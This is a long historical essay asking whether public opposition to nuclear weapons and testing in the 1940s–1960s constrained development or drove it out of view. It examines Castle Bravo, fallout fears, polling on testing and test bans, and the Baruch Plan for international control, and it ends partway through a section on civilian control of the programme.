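# Did public opposition to nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s constrain their development or push it underground, and what does that suggest for AI?

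## What was being built, and what did people object to?

Nuclear weapons are explosives that draw their energy from the nuclei of atoms. The United States built the first ones in secret during the Second World War and dropped two of them on Japanese cities in August 1945. By 1963 the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested their own, and the world's stock had grown from a handful of bombs to tens of thousands. Over the same period, what began as unease among scientists had become mass protest. Much of that protest opposed test explosions rather than the weapons themselves. The tests scattered radioactive material over people far from the test sites.

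Public protest may have slowed the building of nuclear weapons, moved some of it elsewhere, or led officials to hide more of it. Some people now hope that public pressure will restrain artificial intelligence, while others warn that it would only drive the work out of sight. The nuclear record offers one of the few historical tests of either expectation.

The main dates are these:

- **July and August 1945:** The United States sets off the first nuclear explosion in New Mexico, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
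- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first bomb.
- **1 November 1952:** The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb device, code-named Mike, in the Marshall Islands in the central Pacific.
- **1 March 1954:** The American test Bravo, also in the Marshall Islands, contaminates inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat.
- **Late 1958:** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stop testing. This moratorium lasts until 1961.
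- **5 August 1963:** The same three governments sign a treaty that, as the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994) summarises it, bans tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. Underground tests remain legal.

### Fission, fusion and the need for tests

In a fission bomb, a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 into two lighter ones. This releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Splitting every nucleus in one pound of uranium releases about as much energy as 8,000 tons of TNT, according to *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of the US government's handbook on the subject. The 1945 bombs had a yield (the energy of the explosion) of very roughly 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT), from the fission of only about two and a half pounds of material.

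A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, in which light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, join together. Fusion needs temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, so designers used a fission explosion to start it. Adding fusion raised yields from thousands of tons of TNT to millions (Glasstone and Dolan 1977, preface to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*). Fusion also releases fast neutrons that can split uranium-238, the common form of uranium. As a result, a typical hydrogen bomb gets about half its energy from fission, which produces most of the radioactive residue. The hydrogen bomb was therefore also a very large fission bomb that produced a lot of radioactive residue, which is a good part of why it caused so much more alarm than earlier fission bombs.

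Weapon designers in the 1950s could not rely on calculation alone. They fired test explosions to choose between rival theories, to save months of calculation, and to check a finished weapon before it entered the stockpile. Only the last kind of test needed a real weapon. The Mike device, for example, weighed 80,000 pounds, needed refrigeration for its liquid fuel and filled a three-storey building, so no aircraft could have carried it. But the American Castle test series in the spring of 1954 showed that a weapon in the megaton class (millions of tons of TNT) could weigh less than 10,000 pounds. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history from the American weapons establishment, describes the first shot in that series, Bravo, as an experiment to collect the data that designers needed for usable bombs.

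If progress depended this heavily on tests, stopping tests looked like a way to stop new designs, though factories could still make copies of bombs that already worked.

### What happened at Bravo

The United States tested the Bravo nuclear device on a reef at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and the largest of any American test. The Brookings Institution's *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the device's solid lithium fuel, which contributed far more energy than the designers had calculated. They had not ruled out such a large yield, however. Kunkle and Ristvet found a message that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory sent eleven days before the test, giving about 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning.

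Bravo's unexpectedly high yield probably does not explain the disaster, although that has become the standard explanation. The fireball touched the reef and vaporised some ten million tons of coral, sand and water, according to an estimate in the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). Radioactive residue stuck to this debris and fell back to earth within hours as fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the cloud would have reached inhabited atolls at the planned yield too, and the measurements from later shots make this easy to believe. Someone who stayed on Rongelap, an atoll about 125 miles from the explosion, would have received around 180 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from Bravo. The next shot, fired from a barge, had a yield of 11 megatons but added only 11 roentgens. Winds differed between the two days, so the barge does not account for all of the difference.

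Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons. He told the public that the wind had shifted, but the task force's own weather officers objected that their forecast had been about right.

On Rongelap people saw the flash, felt the heat and then found a powder falling from the sky. The local health practitioner, Jabwe, guessed what it was and closed the wells. A mix-up in the radio room of the command ship delayed the aircraft that should have measured radiation on the islands, and a destroyer reached Rongelap only on the morning of 3 March, two days after the test. By then the people there had received an estimated 130 roentgens, while the task force's limit for its own staff was 3.9. Over the following weeks the islanders developed skin burns, their hair fell out and their blood counts fell. The Navy evacuated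 236 islanders altogether, and 28 American servicemen, but left some 400 people on another atoll, Ailuk, although ships were available and the expected dose there was above the staff limit. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that the best reason for leaving them may have been the risk of accidents, even deaths, in an unplanned evacuation. They estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed.

The government meant to keep almost all of this secret. It had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified papers, describes an administration anxious to keep even the word "thermonuclear" out of public discussion. The secrecy failed because a tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had been working just outside the exclusion zone with 23 Japanese fishermen aboard. The zone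 was meant to keep foreign observers away, not to mark where fallout might land. The boat reached its home port on 14 March with its crew and fish contaminated, and two days later the story was in the international press.

The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed an infection caused by excessive transfusions, while the National Security Archive describes a liver illness that radiation may have aggravated. Even if the American doctors were right, Kuboyama was given transfusions only because the ash had fallen on the boat.

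### Strontium-90 and the two objections

Coarse debris like Bravo's endangers people within a few hundred miles. Hydrogen bombs also threw fine particles into the stratosphere, where they could drift around the globe for months or years before coming down, so parents in America and Europe began to worry about tests in the Pacific. They learned to fear strontium-90 in particular, a fission product that behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk absorb the strontium into their bones and teeth. It keeps giving off radiation there, and half of it remains after about 29 years. The dose to any one child was tiny next to what the people of Rongelap received. Scientists disagreed about how many extra cancers a tiny dose would cause when spread over the whole human population, and in the 1950s nobody had the data to settle it. In February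 1955 the AEC listed strontium-90 among the most hazardous components of fallout, and assured Americans in the same report that testing posed little danger to health.

People feared fallout, but they also objected to the weapon itself. At a press conference on 31 March 1954, Strauss said that a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to destroy any city. Unlike fallout, which was already injuring people in peacetime, the destruction of cities was a future threat, and no change in testing methods would remove it.

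The demands that reached Washington in 1954 differed in how much they would have affected weapons development. In April, Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests in their area or, failing that, to require precautions and compensation. In October, Japan's foreign minister asked the United States to test as far away as possible, or else to make the explosions smaller. Washington could have granted most of these requests and still built every weapon it wanted. But Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, asked for a standstill on all testing, which would have affected development directly.

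### What opposition could have changed

"Development" here means designing, testing and producing weapons. Opposition might have affected any of these, and also whether new countries acquired the bomb or anyone used it again. Success in one area did not guarantee success in another, since a government could stop testing but keep producing weapons, or build thousands of bombs without ever using them.

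| Where opposition might act | Evidence of a real constraint | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Officials drop or delay a type of weapon and name opposition as a reason in private papers | Designers abandon a type because a better one works |
| Testing | Fewer or smaller explosions overall | The same explosions in another place |
| Production | Fewer warheads than the military had asked for | Output falls once the military has what it wanted |
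| Spread to new countries | A country able to build the bomb declines, partly for fear of its voters | A country lacks the means, or relies on an ally's bombs |
| Use | Leaders reject a strike partly because of how the public would react | Leaders fear retaliation, or never face the choice |

The phrase "pushed underground" can also mislead, even when it is literally true, because it can mean displacement or concealment. *Displacement* is work that opposition moves to another place or form, and the most obvious example is nuclear testing that moves from the open air to deep shafts. *Concealment* is work or decisions that officials keep from voters, parliaments or the publics of allied countries. Either kind of test can be public or secret, since even an open-air test can be hidden if the atoll is remote enough. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) counts 1,051 American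 tests up to the end of 1992. The government did not disclose 204 of them until December 1993, but outside observers had already detected 111 of those, so most of the tests were not secret.

Limits on nuclear testing and secrecy about it were not always responses to public opposition. President Truman at first refused to allow tests inside the continental United States. Kunkle and Ristvet say his motive was propaganda: a bomb too fearsome to test at home would impress foreign audiences. The three American tests of 1948 took place almost entirely out of public view, and voters learned little about them. Officials concealed them to deny information to rival powers, and there was no mass protest yet to hide from.

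Each of these judgements depends on what governments would have done if nobody had objected, and the Castle series shows how easily dates can mislead. As the uproar over Bravo grew, the scientists in charge called off two further shots whose devices were ready on site, but the reasons that Kunkle and Ristvet report are technical. Bravo had worked so well that one of the designs was obsolete, and another test had failed in a way that showed the other design would fail too. The scientific director did add that such a large explosion lacked sufficient justification, and Bravo's aftermath very likely played some part in that judgement. Likewise, the task force had begun developing its barges in 1952, partly to reduce local fallout, well before the fishing boat incident made fallout widely known.

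Comparing countries helps a little. The Soviet government joined both the moratorium and the treaty although it faced no contested elections or free press, so protest at home cannot fully explain what the powers did together. Private papers help more, because they record what officials wanted before they had to defend it. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised against any moratorium. They thought it might bring brief political advantages but would have far-reaching military disadvantages. The Eisenhower administration briefly considered a halt after Nehru's appeal, but rejected it because it wanted to keep its technical lead and saw no way to enforce a ban. Washington therefore preferred to keep testing, and in 1954 it did so despite the outcry. It stopped four years later. By then public pressure had grown, but more hydrogen bomb designs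 had also been tested, so any account that credits public pressure for the halt has to consider those tests too.

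## Did the public turn against nuclear weapons?

After Bravo, pressure on Washington built up from scientists, clergy, foreign governments and protesters. But polls were frequent enough to show fairly clearly that most Americans did not turn against the bomb between 1945 and 1963, or even against testing it. They wanted the United States to keep testing as long as the Soviet Union was free to do so. They also liked the idea of both countries stopping together, and much of the confusion about public opinion in these years comes from treating those two views as one.

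### The first years

In the last week of August 1945, just after Japan surrendered, the polling firm Gallup asked Americans whether the development of the atomic bomb was a good thing or a bad thing. 69% said good and 17% said bad. In a column that September, Gallup's founder explained that people credited the bomb with shortening the war and expected useful atomic energy to follow.

When the firm repeated the question, 55% said good and 38% said bad in 1947, and 59% said good and 29% said bad in 1949, according to Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. By 1990 the balance had reversed, with 37% saying good and 56% or 58% saying bad (Moore's table and text differ).

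Approval fell after the war but recovered slightly between 1947 and 1949, and by the 1949 poll the Soviet Union had a bomb too. The reversal came later, but nobody can date it from these figures because Moore lists no results between 1949 and 1990, a period that includes all the years of protest against testing. The question is also limited, because a person could wish that nobody had ever invented the bomb and still want the United States to have more bombs than anyone else.

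A 1946 survey better shows how much people thought about the bomb. A committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American academic body, arranged interviews that June and August, before and after the first peacetime tests at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, while a third could not say what the United Nations was for. Few doubted the bomb's power, yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

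Only about one in seven of the people who were unworried about the bomb argued that it posed no threat to the country. Most accepted that it was dangerous but said that they could do nothing about it, were too busy, or considered it a problem for scientists and officials. "I let the government worry about it," one of them said. Another was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples and saw no reason to think about the bomb. Well over a third of the public also expected American scientists to find a defence before any other country had a bomb to use. Eberhart predicted that a threatening incident would end this calm and provoke a strong public reaction.

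Americans did become more frightened. In January 1951, half of those Gallup polled said they would feel unsafe in their own community in an atomic war, while 42% said they would feel safe. But fear of an atomic war can lead people to want either fewer bombs in the world or more bombs than the enemy has. Two thirds of the same sample wanted the United States to use the bomb first if an all-out war with Russia came.

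### Graham's five levels of support

Bravo was surely the kind of incident that Eberhart had in mind. The fullest study of American opinion on Bravo and the tests that followed is *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Graham collected more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988, including confidential ones the State Department commissioned from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC). The collection included 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of an elite group on the test ban alone.

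Graham wanted to know whether public opinion affects arms control policy, which many political scientists at the time doubted. The thesis compares opinion with government decisions on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the 1963 test ban treaty, and two later rounds of negotiation over missiles and missile defences. Graham divided each case into four stages: getting onto the president's agenda, negotiation, Senate ratification and implementation. Before crediting public opinion with a decision, Graham checked that the policy matched public opinion, that the opinion came first, and that government papers showed signs that officials knew about the polls and took them into account.

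The thesis also sorts public support into five levels and makes a claim about how much each one can achieve.

| Share of the public in favour | Graham's name for it | Claimed influence on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50%, but still the largest group | Plurality | Rarely affects decisions |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can ignore it, but gives opponents an opening for a counter-attack |
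| 60–69% | Consensus | Affects policy even when powerful agencies object |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Government acts on it, and opponents stop contesting the decision |
| 80% or more | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps all opposition away |

Graham set "consensus" at around two thirds because the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to ratify a treaty. That is a reasonable starting point, although senators do not vote in proportion to the polls. The claims in the right-hand column are harder to accept as a general law, because Graham drew them from the same four cases they are supposed to explain, and they are untested outside those cases. The scale also does not measure how strongly people feel, which mattered for nuclear testing.

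### One controversy, two questions

In April 1954, weeks after the *Lucky Dragon* came home, Gallup told people that some Americans wanted to call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, and asked what they thought. Graham reports that 71% wanted to go ahead. In 1955 and 1956, between 80% and 84% told NORC that the tests should continue. The increase may not be real, since NORC's question did not mention any opposition to the tests, and people find it easier to disagree with the government when they hear that others do. Either way, the strong reaction that Eberhart had predicted was not against American testing.

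Public support for nuclear testing stayed fairly high for years. Across all the polls from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60% supported continued testing and 28% opposed it. In a May 1958 poll in Minnesota, 62% wanted the government to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb tests it had scheduled in the Pacific, while 24% wanted to cancel them.

Graham found only one survey from those years in which a majority opposed American tests in the atmosphere. In that survey, another Minnesota poll, 51% said in March 1960 that it was a poor idea to start testing again that year, and 28% called it a good one. No national survey in the collection shows such a majority. By March 1960 the United States had not tested for more than a year, and people may have preferred to keep it that way. Most people again favoured testing by the middle of 1961, before the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. After it did, 89% of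 Minnesotans approved of the American decision to resume testing too. In July 1963 Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, reported that 82% nationally still approved of that decision, and 45% of the public gave staying ahead of Russia as the reason.

Yet the headline of that article is also correct, since 73% of Americans in the same survey favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban tests. Support for a joint ban was not new in 1963 either, averaging 67% across Graham's polls from the 1950s and early 1960s.

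A pair of questions that NORC asked in 1955 and repeated in 1956 shows how both results can be true. Interviewers first asked whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now. In Graham's worked example, 80% chose to continue and 15% to stop. The interviewers then turned to the 80%, and only to them, and asked whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia and the United States, to sign an agreement to stop. Of this group 62% said yes, and 62% of 80% is about half of the whole sample. The public therefore divided like this:

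| Position | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| Stop American tests now | 15% |
| Continue, but stop if all countries agree to | 50% |
| Continue, and oppose any such agreement | 27% |
| No opinion | 8% |

Graham assumes that people who wanted to stop at once would also have accepted a joint agreement. NORC never asked them, but the assumption seems safe. On that assumption, the first two rows add up to 65% in favour of a joint ban.

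Four fifths of Americans backed the tests if we count only the first question, but two thirds wanted to end them if we use the combined result. Half the public belongs to both majorities, and its position is consistent. The first question did not mention Russia, so most people took "stop" to mean that the United States would stop alone. They did not expect the Soviet Union to follow. In April 1957, 87% of Minnesotans said that Russia could not be counted on to stop its tests if the United States stopped first.

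Distrust also made some people's support for an agreement conditional. In Harris's survey, 73% supported a ban, including 47% who approved without conditions. The other 26% approved only on certain terms, mostly that Russia keep its word or accept inspection.

### Was opinion volatile?

The political scientist Eugene Rosi, who studied the polls from 1954 to 1958, noticed that people answered the two kinds of question differently but still concluded that opinion was volatile. This conclusion fitted a popular theory of the time that the public pays little attention to foreign affairs and swings between moods when it does.

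Graham shows how easy it is to reach this conclusion. If you plot every question about testing on one chart, support for restrictions rises and falls sharply from one poll to the next. If you separate the questions about American testing from those about a joint agreement, you get two much flatter lines. A politician who saw each poll as it came out could easily have thought that voters kept changing their minds.

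Graham's argument is more convincing. In the NORC interviews, the apparent swing happens between one question and the next, too fast to be a change in mood about foreign policy. But "stable" overstates the consistency of the remaining results. Even after Graham removes the questions that seem misleading, the standard deviation (how far results typically lie from their average) is 12.6 percentage points for continued testing and 10.7 for a joint ban. The polls removed from the continued-testing group also include the Minnesota survey that found a majority against testing.

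Removing questions also changes which of Graham's five levels public support falls into. Average support for a joint ban is 67% across all the polls, which counts as a consensus, but 73% without three questions that Graham considers unrepresentative, which counts as preponderance. On the scale, powerful agencies may still fight a policy with consensus support, but opponents no longer bother to contest one with preponderant support. Both figures describe the same public, so the boundaries between levels are not very reliable.

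The moratorium doesn't fit the scale neatly either. Graham argues that Eisenhower and Kennedy went against majority opinion when they agreed to it and kept it going, and that their critics later exploited this to force a return to testing. But the Soviet Union was observing the same halt, and when Gallup asked about the moratorium in November 1959, it described an agreement between the United States and Russia. Americans who thought of it that way were judging something close to the joint ban that most of them liked, although the moratorium had no treaty or inspections. The one majority against new tests also comes from this period. The two presidents may therefore not have been defying the public.

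After the moratorium collapsed in 1961, the United States at first tested only underground. That November, Gallup asked whether it should also start testing in the atmosphere, and more people said no than yes. By March 1962, more than 60% said yes. Graham counts the November result as support for testing in general, since the country was already testing underground and few people seemed to mind. That is probably right, but the result also suggests that many Americans saw underground tests as an acceptable substitute for atmospheric ones, at least for a few months while the Soviet test series was still fresh in the news.

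### How much did fallout matter?

The usual picture of these years is of a country terrified by fallout. The historian Paul Boyer writes in *From Activism to Apathy* that a "full-blown fallout scare pervaded the nation". The share of Americans who could explain what fallout was rose from 17% in March 1955 to 56% in November 1961, the largest gain in public knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear topic. In April 1957, 52% thought that fallout from the tests was a real danger.

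But most people seem to have thought of that danger as a future one. In November 1961, after a very large series of Soviet tests, 61% said that there was not enough fallout in the air to be a danger to people then. Many also saw benefits in testing. In July 1957, 60% accepted the argument that it was needed to develop peaceful nuclear power, and 49% were persuaded by the claim that further tests would lead to bombs with less fallout. For that 49%, worry about fallout could be a reason to continue testing.

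When pollsters asked people why they opposed tests or supported a ban, only about 10% to 20% of the public named fallout. In Iowa in November 1961, 32% opposed a return to atmospheric testing, and 36% of those opponents, or about 12% of everyone polled, feared the fallout. Nationally, Harris found that 10% favoured the 1963 agreement because they wanted to cut fallout, 11% because they wanted to reduce the risk of atomic war, and 16% because they just wanted to find a way to end the tests.

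Even fewer people brought up testing without a prompt. Gallup asked four times in 1959 what the country's most important problem was, and 1% of the public named nuclear testing in three of those polls and 3% in the fourth. Across all the open questions that Graham collected, between 1% and 5% mentioned it. But when interviewers named the subject, an average of 34% expressed interest. In March 1955, 46% claimed a great deal of interest in the hydrogen bomb tests, compared with 29% for the rearmament of Germany and 20% for the United Nations.

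Graham concludes that fallout had a limited effect on public opinion, but the figures do not quite justify that much confidence. In the same thesis, Graham criticises *The American Voter*, the standard study of the 1956 presidential election, for relying on open questions, which make people seem less interested in an issue than they are. Much of the evidence on fallout also comes from open questions, in which people had to think of a reason for themselves. Someone who told Harris that they wanted to end the tests may well have been thinking of strontium-90 in milk, so the 10% to 20% is better treated as a minimum.

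Even so, the polls would have to be very wrong for fallout to have created a mass movement against American testing. In the mid-1950s, only 15% of the public wanted the United States to stop testing without waiting for other countries. In Minnesota in 1958, after another three years of argument about strontium and cancer, still only about a quarter of people wanted to cancel the planned tests.

### The organised minority

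All of this concerns mass opinion, meaning what the general public says in representative surveys. The people who wrote to the White House, joined organisations and marched were a much smaller group. Graham estimates from a range of surveys that fewer than one American in ten has ever taken part in a mass demonstration of any kind.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues instead, in *The Power of Protest* (2004), that the general public mostly agreed with the protesters. But the polls he cites for this come from the 1980s, when 70% to 80% of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons under a proposed treaty with the Soviet Union. These polls fit Graham's pattern fairly well, since Americans had also favored a joint agreement in the 1950s. Most of the public at that time agreed with the protesters when they asked for a treaty, but not when they asked the United States to stop first.

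In the mid-1950s, Americans with college degrees were more likely than other Americans to support testing and less likely to support a joint ban. They came to support a ban only after Eisenhower began to speak in favour of one in 1957, when the general public had already supported it for at least two years. Women and younger adults were somewhat more critical of testing, but the gap between men and women was small. Party loyalty made little difference except around the 1956 election, when the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, campaigned on the issue and opinion split sharply along party lines.

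A small movement can still affect policy if officials mistake it for the public. Graham argues that they usually do, because politicians hear from activists, columnists and letter-writers every day but see well-designed polls only occasionally. Kennedy's staff and his pollster, for instance, did not know until 1963 how strongly Americans supported a joint ban. Polls showing that most Americans were not demanding an end to testing therefore don't settle whether opposition constrained anybody, because a president may have believed that most Americans were demanding one.

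### Opinion abroad

Things looked very different in Japan. After the *Lucky Dragon* returned, a group of women started a petition against nuclear weapons that eventually gathered some 32 million signatures, according to the introduction to Wittner's essay. That was more than a third of the Japanese population. Unlike a survey, a petition doesn't record opposing views, and some people will have signed because a neighbour asked them to. But even if you discount the total heavily, it is far too large to have come only from a small group of committed activists.

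The Japanese movement had been slow to appear in public. People in Hiroshima were already organising in 1946, but American censorship kept detailed accounts of the bombs' effects out of print. The Bravo test then gave people across Japan reason to worry about their food. In August 1955 tens of thousands of delegates, most of them Japanese, met in Hiroshima for a world conference against atomic and hydrogen bombs. The organisation that came out of it split a decade later, in 1965. The dispute was among opponents of the bomb, and arose partly because the Japanese Communist Party took sides in the Cold War.

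Japan and the United States differed so much for two reasons. The argument that the Soviet Union would get ahead persuaded most Americans to support continued testing, but it had much less force in Japan, which had no bomb. The tests had also contaminated fish and killed a radio operator in Japan. Japanese newspaper readers could name people whom fallout had harmed, while most Americans still thought of it as something that might hurt their grandchildren.

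Opposition was also growing among America's European allies. In Britain, more than 100 Labour members of parliament signed petitions for a test ban. Like the American marchers, they were not a representative sample of their country's public, but they were legislators in a close ally that was testing its own bombs. After Bravo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had to defend continued testing to NATO's foreign ministers, who normally supported the United States. That same spring, seven in ten Americans wanted the tests to go ahead.

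## Did public opinion shape the first decisions, from international control to the hydrogen bomb?

In the 1950s most Americans wanted a joint halt to nuclear testing but did not want the United States to stop first. They had held much the same position about the bomb itself since 1945. That position affected the US government's 1946 offer to put atomic energy under international control and its 1950 decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, both made before fallout became a public issue. Public opinion probably helped bring about the offer, but it also limited how generous the offer could be. There is little sign that public opinion would have stopped the hydrogen bomb.

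### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run the federal agency that built dams and supplied power in the Tennessee Valley. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, led its technical consultants. By March they had produced the plan known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

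The consultants did not believe inspectors alone could stop a country from cheating, because the same mines and many of the same plants serve both power stations and bombs. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help produce a weapon. A government that ran such a plant itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to be making.

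*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the consultants tried to make this safe for everyone. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own plants in stages and keep working on atomic weapons until the Authority existed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would be very hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists soon criticised that idea, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped.

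Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes only one major change he made, which was that violators would face certain punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Graham counts the punishments and the veto as separate changes and adds two more. Baruch cut back international ownership after uranium mine owners lobbied him, and he required safeguards to be in place before any other part of the plan took effect.

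Graham's longer list is more useful because Moscow had reason to object to the order of the steps as well as to the loss of the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would have guaranteed the elimination of its stockpile only after the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb.

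Baruch presented the plan in June 1946. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Gromyko's proposal kept the Security Council veto and left each government to punish its own violators. At the end of December, Baruch's plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and everyone understood the Soviet abstention as a veto.

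### Did the public put control on the agenda?

Graham counts five attempts to interest governments in controlling the bomb while it was still secret, all of which failed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, for example, met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and persuaded neither. But on 3 October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Truman told Congress that he would seek talks, although most of his cabinet and the military opposed the idea.

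Graham concludes that Truman committed to the principle of international control in large part because of public opinion, and also because of pressure from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, whose own public was aroused too. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that domestic pressure led Truman to commit before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

The dates of the polls are a problem for this argument. The surveys Graham cites as evidence of very strong support for control come from December 1945 and March 1946, after Truman had spoken. The December survey was a confidential poll that Byrnes ordered and NORC finished within 24 hours, and Graham thinks it reinforced Byrnes's growing support for control. The cabinet had discussed polls in September, when it first debated the issue, but those polls were about sharing the atomic "secret", which most people opposed.

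Still, Graham is probably right that publicity mattered. Once everybody knew about the bomb, even officials who disliked international control did not argue against talks. This suggests that Truman could not easily have ignored the subject, but not that he was following a poll.

### The "secret"

Between August 1945 and October 1946, Gallup asked four times whether the United Nations Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs or the United States should keep it (at first together with Britain). Each time, between 64% and 75% wanted to keep it, and no more than 25% chose the Security Council. Yet in February 1946, 85% told NORC that other countries would work out how to make the bomb on their own. Most Americans wanted to keep the secret even though they seem to have understood that this would only delay other countries.

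They were wrong to think there was a single secret to keep. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already in print, and that a bomb programme mainly needed factories, money and skilled engineers. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, still talked about the secret. He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

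The idea badly damaged the case for international control. When the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed approaching Moscow in September 1945, opponents leaked to newspapers that supporters of control wanted to share the secret. Truman denied it, but from then on supporters had to keep explaining that they were not proposing to do so.

NORC later asked people what they would accept after countries had agreed on a system of control and set it up. Graham reprints the results:

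| What control would require of the United States | In favour, February 1947 | October 1947 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let United Nations inspectors check that it keeps its agreements | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| Stop making atomic bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| Put its atomic factories under an international agency | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| Destroy the bombs it has | 39% | 40% | 57% |
| Give the agency all the information it needs | 40% | 41% | 45% |

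People were much more willing to let in foreign inspectors than to share information, which any international agency would have needed to do its job. In October 1949, just after news of the first Soviet test, more people would have given up the bombs than the know-how. The increase in 1949 may be partly due to new wording, since NORC now specified that all other countries would also have to stop making bombs and destroy theirs.

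### Did voters harden the American offer?

Graham argues that public opinion helped turn the Acheson–Lilienthal report into the almost non-negotiable Baruch Plan. The evidence is better for some of Baruch's changes than for others. Abolishing the veto was popular. People also liked inspection, but they did not distinguish between Baruch's version and the original, and Graham found no poll about punishments. Baruch went against a small majority on international ownership. Graham's explanation is that public support below 60% rarely defeats an organised lobby, but the NORC poll that found this majority dates from 1947, after Baruch had resigned.

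Few people could have had a view on these details anyway, since only 29% had heard of Baruch's plan in July 1946. The public's dislike of sharing probably ruled out a more generous American offer, and Baruch seems to have decided most of the rest.

Baruch did watch the polls closely, mainly to decide when to end the negotiations. When his colleague Fred Eberstadt suggested to the Soviet side that they end the talks, Baruch was furious and said that they must go on "until the people generally come to the opinion we have". He allowed no changes to the American position in the meantime. That autumn the polls showed more support for building bombs and more distrust of Russia, and Baruch asked for permission to end the talks by the end of the year.

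The public was not quite as rigid as he was. In November 1946 slightly more people favoured than opposed a one-year halt in making bombs while the talks went on, but 68% rejected the United States giving up its bombs alone. Henry Wallace, who had left Truman's cabinet in September after attacking its foreign policy, called for an end to production rather than a pause. Graham thinks this was a mistake, and that the public would have accepted a pause more readily. That may be right, but Wallace was also asking for cooperation with Russia just as Americans were giving up on it. Of the people who had heard of Wallace's dispute with Byrnes, 80% sided with Byrnes's harder line.

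### Would a softer plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the negotiations would have failed even with better-informed officials and a clearer policy. By August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb. Any inspection system thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the Americans a great deal about Soviet territory and industry, which Stalin saw as a danger in itself.

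The stages caused a similar problem, because only one of the two countries had bombs. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before he decided whether to continue negotiating. But if the United States had disarmed first, as Gromyko wanted, it would have had no protection against a secret Soviet programme.

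American officials were not very keen on a deal either. Many believed Groves's estimate and expected the United States to stay ahead for years without a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions.

These two accounts are mostly compatible. Graham explains why Washington made an offer and why supporters of control could not improve it, while Zaidi and Dafoe explain why Moscow would probably have refused a better one too. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right about Stalin, American voters did not cause the failure. But voters made it easier for Baruch to stand firm, and they would have made a more generous approach politically damaging for anyone else who tried it.

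### The scientists win civilian control

While diplomats argued over international control, American scientists were fighting over who would run the programme at home. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the military backed. Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it, although Oppenheimer and other senior figures supported it. Some thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby, give speeches and talk to reporters. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill to put civilians in charge.

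This movement reached people who normally took little interest in politics. Paul Boyer (1998) writes in *Fallout* that his father, a largely apolitical businessman, had kept a 1946 pamphlet by the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, and had underlined passages in it.

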